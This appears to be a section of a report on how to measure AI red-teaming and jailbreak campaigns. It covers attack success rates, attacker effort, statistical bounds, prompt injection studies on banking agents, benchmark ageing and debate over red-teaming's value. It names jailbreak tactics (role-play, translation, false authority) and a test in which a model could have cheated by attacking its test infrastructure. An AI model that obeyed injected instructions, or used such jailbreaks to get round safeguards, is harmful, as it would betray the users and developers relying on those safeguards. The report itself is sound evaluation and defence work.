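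The number of attempts can change which of two models looks weaker. Suppose model A complies on 5% of attempts at every request, while model B always complies with one request in ten and never with the others. If a request counts as a success when any attempt works, one attempt per request gives a success rate of 5% for A and 10% for B. With 50 attempts, the rate is 92% for A and still 10% for B. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they raised the temperature on Llama 2. The success rate for single attempts stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 attempts rose steadily because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

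Publishing the rate for several numbers of attempts solves much of this problem. An organiser who has saved n verdicts for a request, c of them successes, can calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two successes in 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 36%. The organiser then averages the results over all requests.

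OpenAI has published results of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. On a set of prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A chart also shows results for one and ten attempts. If every scenario were equally hard, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol.

These formulas suit automated attacks better than human ones, because an expert's chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

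### Attempts, time and compute

When successes are too rare for a success rate to separate two targets, the effort behind each success may still do so.

| Measure | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with a fixed number of attempts | Attacks succeed fairly often, but not nearly always | Cannot separate targets near 0% or 100% |
| Attempts to first success | All attempts take similar work | An attempt can be one line or a two-day conversation |
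| Expert time | The question is what an attack costs a skilled person | Depends on what the expert already knows |
| Compute | Software carries out the attack | Better attack software needs less of it |

The o1-preview campaign measured attacker effort by counting attempts, which works only if an attempt takes about the same amount of work on every target. If testers write quick prompts for a weak model and long role-plays for a strong one, the number of attempts will understate the difference in effort.

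Measuring effort in hours avoids this problem but requires careful rules. An expert might spend one hour writing attack software and then let it run for ten, so the organiser should record working time and running time separately. The organiser also has to decide whether to count time spent reading the model's documentation or looking for known jailbreaks.

As with counts of attempts, an average of the hours spent has to include the unsuccessful searches. Suppose five experts each have up to 20 hours. Three succeed after 3, 6 and 11 hours, and the other two use all 20 hours without succeeding. The successful three averaged 6.7 hours, but the group spent 60 hours in total, or 20 hours per success. The median for all five, 11 hours, is also a fair summary, because it doesn't depend on how long the other two would have needed.

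Developers now report automated effort in computing time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. For Astra, it estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing, counting only the computation used by the model under attack and not by the attacking software. Because this estimate is partial and OpenAI's attackers had become more efficient, the smaller figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less thoroughly.

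### The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak times

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system its report covers, so it compares systems by how long its experts take to find one. Davies (2025), whose team at the institute does this work, gave further figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
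| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

Attacker effort also depends on the type of access. Anyone who can download a model can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off its filters. According to the published summary of the talk, such open models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

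The fortyfold difference comes from tests that were similar in some ways. Both concerned biological misuse and required a universal jailbreak, and the two attacks worked about equally well. But the attackers had very different starting points. The 10-minute jailbreak used a public attack that, according to Davies, the team already knew, while the experts had to invent a new attack for the second system. The shorter time therefore measures how long it took to find and apply a known technique, while the longer one includes the research needed to discover one.

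If nobody had published that attack, the first system might also have taken hours to break. If it had taken three hours, the ratio would have been a little over two. An attacker could also break the second system in ten minutes if someone published the seven-hour jailbreak before the developer fixed it. The fortyfold figure reasonably describes what a well-informed attacker faced at the time of each test, because real attackers can use public jailbreaks too, but it is a poor estimate of how much the safeguards themselves had improved.

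The experts' growing experience would have the opposite effect. Davies says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress. If the team was more skilled by the second test, it would have needed more than seven hours with its earlier skills.

The institute gives one time for each system and does not report how many testers there were or how much their times varied. Such times can vary enormously by luck. If an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, a single search on each system would put the true ratio of average times between about 1.1 and 1,600, with 95% confidence (this interval and the next are additional calculations). Five independent searches per system with the same averages would narrow the interval to between 11 and 160. The second system was very probably harder to break, but the ratio of 40 is highly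 uncertain.

It is also unclear how far the figure describes a trend. Recent models from different developers differed about tenfold in the same category, so the choice of systems alone can produce a large ratio. The institute notes that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and categories measured. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

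In April 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over several steps. The time is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two tests covered different categories and tasks, so they do not show that progress has stalled. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

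For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming companies. Their testers could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which gave them a considerable advantage over ordinary users. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbroken model to still be able to do the harmful task. However, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that obtained some help with developing software exploits, and the company added protections against them.

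OpenAI did not publish how many hours the four companies spent, so their result can't be compared with the institute's times. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is again assumed to be constant per minute, a search that finds none implies, with 95% confidence, that the average time to find one is at least a third of the time spent. For testers with the companies' skills and access, that minimum would be 100 hours if the companies had worked for 300 hours in total, and five hours if they had worked for 15.

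## What a campaign can and cannot establish

Four outside companies attacked GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A reader could conclude that these particular testers failed, that jailbreaks of Astra are rare, or that Astra is safe. These conclusions need very different amounts of evidence. The table below lists the possible conclusions from a campaign, from easiest to hardest to establish.

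| Conclusion | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One example that others can reproduce, and an agreed definition of failure | People dispute the definition, or the developer changes the system |
| One target resists these testers better than another | Comparable testers, effort, requests and judging | Other attackers may rank the targets differently |
| Failures are rare | Many independent attempts of the kind real attackers would make | Attackers adapt and share their methods |
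| The system is safe | Evidence about every plausible attack and about harm in the real world | No campaign can supply this alone |

### One failure or one comparison

A single reproducible example proves that a failure exists, provided people agree on what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a case where they disagreed. Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. They could have settled the dispute by running the prompts if they had first agreed on a definition. Even an undisputed failure may not last because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, developers often change their systems after release.

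A comparison of two targets is harder to establish, and it applies only to attackers like those who took part. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes experienced testers' attacks on four defences, all built on the same small Llama 3 model. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, alter the model's internal processing to prevent harmful replies. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the human testers broke CYGNET more often. The automated results for CYGNET came from an earlier paper, so the two kinds of test were not perfectly matched. Still, a developer who relied on the automated results could have chosen the defence that people found easier to break.

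### When every attempt fails

Suppose that testers make 2,000 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could be zero, but it could also be small enough for 2,000 failures in a row to be unsurprising. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

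p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If every one of n independent attempts fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 failed attempts the bound is about 0.15%, which would still allow 1,500 successes in a million attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, far more than an expert team could make by hand.

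The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every success. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes that a human annotator found. If a judge with the same miss rate had scored the 2,000 attempts, the upper bound would rise from 0.15% to about 0.55%.

Attempts by the same person are not independent either. If 20 testers made 100 attempts each and all failed, a cautious analyst would count one failure per tester, or 20 in total. The upper bound is then about 14%, but it now applies to the share of similar testers who would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Among 1,000 attackers with the same skills, as many as 140 might get through. Asking the same 20 people for more attempts would not lower this figure, though it would show that attackers need more than 100 attempts.

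A campaign can also find no successful attacks for reasons other than the model's robustness. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injections against AI agents that handled tasks such as banking. With the default instructions, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in the reported trials, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked detail. When the researchers told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification, human experts found attacks that worked on 97.6% of the banking cases they tried.

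### Attackers who adapt and share

The rule of three applies to future attempts only if they resemble the ones in the campaign. Real attackers read each refusal and change their approach, so a long run of failures may help them find an attack that works.

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows that a fixed set of attacks can badly understate what attackers can do. The researchers first tried seven attack templates on 130 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. All 910 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 failed. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.33% on the success rate, and treating each case as one observation gives 2.3%. Human experts then wrote new attacks while watching how the agents responded, and at least one of these attacks worked on Opus 4.7 in 6 of 42 banking cases, or 14.3%. The percentages do not measure the same thing, because the two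 tests used different sets of cases and the second allowed hundreds of attempts on each case. But the second test still shows that the first result was not a limit on what attackers could do.

Sharing also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If a million attempts were independent, about ten would succeed. But suppose the first success is a universal jailbreak, its finder posts it online, and 10,000 people each try it once before the developer blocks it. If the jailbreak works half the time, there will be about 5,000 successes.

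For a jailbreak that people can copy, the success rate per attempt matters less than how soon someone finds it, how far it spreads and how quickly the developer responds. A campaign mainly provides evidence about the first of these. OpenAI relies partly on quick repairs, and asked the four companies to submit full records of their attacks so its staff could reproduce and fix any weakness.

### Estimating the attacks nobody has found

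When a campaign does produce successes, their variety gives some indication of what the testers missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the probability that the next success will be of a type nobody has seen before:

chance of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of successes

Suppose testers find 20 successful attacks. Seven use role-play, five use translation, two claim false authority, two split the request into parts, and the other four each use a trick that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

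If we remove each of the 20 attacks in turn, exactly four turn out to be of a type that doesn't appear among the other 19. So four times in 20, the removed attack would have been a surprise.

An organiser could use this to estimate the attack success rate after a repair. If 10% of attempts succeeded and the developer then blocked all eight known types, about 2% would still succeed, as long as the attackers carried on exactly as before. In practice, attackers who find role-play blocked will put that effort into something else, so the rate may be higher.

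The estimate also depends on how the analyst sorts the attacks. Grouping the four single tricks as "other" would reduce it to zero, while splitting role-play into seven kinds would raise it to 55%. Often no choice is obviously correct. For example, Li and colleagues asked testers to label each jailbreak with one main tactic, although a jailbreak could combine several.

A campaign's rules can also distort the estimate. In the o1-preview campaign, reviewers checked that successful prompts were varied. If reviewers rejected every near-copy, each success would be the only one of its type, and the estimate would be 100% even if only a few tricks were left to find. If testers copied each other, repeated types would make the estimate too low.

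Good–Turing also assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it cannot account for a new team, better attack software or a technique published later. The result is a probability that doesn't reflect severity, so even a single unseen type might be a universal jailbreak. The formula also cannot be used for a campaign with no successes, which is when a developer would most like to know what remains undiscovered.

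Because of these limits, even thousands of failed attacks cannot prove that a system is safe. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. In a separate test of Astra's own conduct, the model had the chance to cheat on difficult hacking exercises by attacking the test's infrastructure. It never did, but OpenAI notes that this result does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

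### Forbidden output and real harm

Most campaigns count forbidden outputs, but an output causes harm only if someone can use it. The UK AI Security Institute reports its jailbreak times with the caveat that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

Expert review sometimes raises doubts about a response that scored well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra without refusal training on a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. One response was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on both criteria. But according to OpenAI, SecureBio's experts had concerns about the method's efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether the method would work in practice.

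A campaign's results also depend on how it defines success. Under the strict rule that Zhang and colleagues used, an agent that sent money to the wrong account counted as having resisted the attack, even if it had tried to obey the attacker. A looser rule that counted such attempts as successes raised attack success rates by up to 6.2 percentage points. The strict rule comes closer to measuring the attacker's gain. The looser rule better measures whether the agent follows injected instructions, which matters because a small improvement in the agent's accuracy could turn those failed transfers into real losses.

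The harm from an influence campaign depends on how people react. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run such a campaign, and its score reached the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared too easy to distinguish between capable models.

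### Trials that vary people's access to a model

Researchers can study harm more directly by giving some people a model and others only their usual tools, then comparing what the two groups achieve. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference between the groups shows what access to the model adds. A red-teaming campaign has no such comparison group.

RAND, an American research organisation, published an early exercise of this kind in 2024. Teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. Models have improved so much since then that the exercise is now mainly of historical interest.

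The UK AI Security Institute later found a large difference on a narrower task, in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 5% of the internet group succeeded, this would correspond to about 20% of the model group, and if 20% succeeded, to about 54%. The institute's summary does not mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even with a feasible protocol, recovering a virus takes equipment and practical skill.

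An invented example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose that 1,000 novices attempt a harmful task and 5% would succeed with the internet alone. A model that answered every question would raise this to 15%, but its safeguards stop 80% of the novices from getting help. The success rate of the other 200 rises by 10 percentage points, so the model adds 20 successes. An access trial can estimate the 10-point increase, and a campaign with novice attackers can estimate the share who get past the safeguards. If the model's answers were no more useful than a web search, the model would add no successes even if it were easy to jailbreak.

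Access trials also have serious limits. Researchers cannot ethically run the real task, so they have to use a harmless substitute or stop at the planning stage. Recruiting and training participants can take longer than the interval between model releases. And a trial with a few dozen novices provides little evidence about the rare attacker who is skilled, patient and well funded. An expert red-teaming campaign is a more realistic test of what that attacker could do.

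### How attacks become fixed tests, and why the tests age

Expert attacks are expensive, so developers reuse them. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for the image generator DALL-E 3. Human testers found weaknesses involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts, using the testers' prompts as examples. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. Staff could repeat this test quickly and cheaply on later versions.

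Sometimes a discovery leads to a new test. After testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI studied whether one model could encrypt a message that another model could read.

A fixed test gives every model the same attacks, so differences in testers' skill and effort do not affect the comparison. The prompt injection test that OpenAI reported for Astra, for example, contains 1,810 curated attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in the first four months of 2026. They cover coding, computer use and other tool use. The estimated success rates within 15 attempts were 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better. But the competitions ended months before Astra's release, so the attacks were probably not adapted to its weaknesses. An attacker working directly on Astra could therefore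 achieve a higher success rate.

Fixed tests become less informative once developers train models to resist similar attacks. OpenAI trains against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red to test the results. On OpenAI's internal test of hidden instructions in outside content, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell about 18-fold on that test, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. The two tests use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with training that helps most against attacks like those in the training data.

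Building a fixed test from attacks that beat an older model also favours newer models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on 50 of 1,000 possible attacks, and only 10 attacks beat both. If testers use the 50 attacks that beat the older model, it will resist none of them, while the newer model will resist 80%.

Eventually, models pass a test almost every time, and it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests for this reason. External benchmarks may also stop being able to distinguish between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and Mythos 5.1 later became the company's most robust model on an external benchmark of this kind. Developers who compete on the same benchmark have a strong incentive to train against similar attacks.

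Organisers can keep a fixed test useful for longer by leaving some of its attacks out of training. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that the company had not used to produce training data. Results on that half are better evidence of general robustness, but they cover only the attacks that one attacker found. New attacks from people outside the company are a stronger check, which is one reason to keep running expert campaigns after building automated tests.

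### People and automated attackers

In 2024, skilled people were clearly better at jailbreaking than the automated attacks then in common use. Li and colleagues had up to three testers try each of 240 harmful requests against the four defences, giving each tester up to 30 minutes. On the three defences with public code, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against CYGNET, for which an earlier paper had reported no successful automated attacks, they succeeded on 70.4% of the requests.

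Much of the human advantage may have come from the rules, which gave automated attacks only one message but let people hold a conversation. About 92% of successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. Li and colleagues urged caution in comparing the human and automated results. Automated attackers can now hold long conversations and adapt to replies, as in OpenAI's multi-turn tests, and GPT-Red has found more working prompt injections than human entrants in a competition that used the same scenarios.

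The recent study by Zhang and colleagues is a useful comparison because it combined the two approaches. It tested a defence called Pictionary, which converts untrusted text into an image before the agent reads it. Models are trained mostly to obey written text, so they are less likely to follow the same instruction in a picture.

Seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours attacking agents built on four models, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see the agents' replies and actions, and they submitted 2,894 attack strategies. Of these, 386 worked on at least one model, either as text or as an image. That is about one success every 22 minutes, or $52 per success, though many of the strategies may have been variations on the same idea.

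The researchers also used two automated attackers. One trained a small language model to write short endings for a fixed attack template, with 200 attempts for each combination of model, task and goal. The other used AI agents to write and refine whole templates, and produced 225 attacks for each model and form of delivery. The researchers then tried every discovered attack on every model.

| Model | Text: people alone | Text: all attackers | Image: people alone | Image: all attackers |
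|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

Each percentage is the share of banking cases in which at least one attack worked. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results directly, because people attempted 42 cases and the combined test covered 45. But the percentages for these four models all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 42, not 45, so the comparison is probably sound.

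Automated attacks added a great deal against GPT-5.4 mini, where they broke 15 cases that people had not. They apparently added nothing against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the two most robust models. People had worked on these two models directly, while the automated attackers had developed their attacks on other models, so the results do not show that people are better at attacking strong models. They show that a campaign using only one kind of attacker can miss many weaknesses. Pictionary also helped far more on some models than on others.

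In tests of Astra, automated searches found jailbreaks that the outside companies did not. But OpenAI's internal attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, which made the search easier. The companies also combined human work with automation, so their result does not measure what people can find on their own.

Experts now do much of their work before and after the attacks. For Astra, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a two-day workshop that helped OpenAI define the biological threats to test for. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples that OpenAI used to test its misuse monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that some of the difficult requests in its safety tests came from human red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues predicted part of this change in 2024. They expected automation to save people's time for the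 most valuable areas and more capable models to require more knowledgeable judges.

### The "security theatre" debate

In the best-known criticism of AI red-teaming, a 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks to test, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. Organisers had published specific examples of harmful output for only three of the six exercises in the review, and there was no standard for what they should disclose.

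Feffer and colleagues mainly criticise vague public claims. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, alongside other methods. They also propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, whether testers' resources match those of a real adversary, and who is responsible for fixing the problems testers find.

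Turning red-teaming into a formal pass-or-fail requirement could make it less likely to find problems. Feffer and colleagues cite an argument from 2000 that red-teaming is not an audit, and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. A company that needs to pass also has a reason to choose easy categories, short deadlines or inexperienced testers.

Defenders of red-teaming can point to fixes it prompted. Before OpenAI released its first DALL-E 2 system, testers found that they could get sexual images by describing visually similar things instead, and the company strengthened its safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues present such testing as one source of evidence alongside automated attacks, standard benchmarks, outside assessments and research on real effects. They agree with critics that red-teaming is not a panacea, and say it needs thresholds set by outsiders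 and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

The two sides therefore disagree more about whether companies' public accounts give red-teaming too much weight than about what it can do. The repairs are strong evidence that campaigns can be useful, but they do not show that a company would delay a profitable release because of a bad result. An organiser could address that doubt by publishing, before testing starts, which findings would delay the release and who would decide. Readers would also need to know how long the testers worked, which OpenAI did not report for the four companies that attacked Astra.
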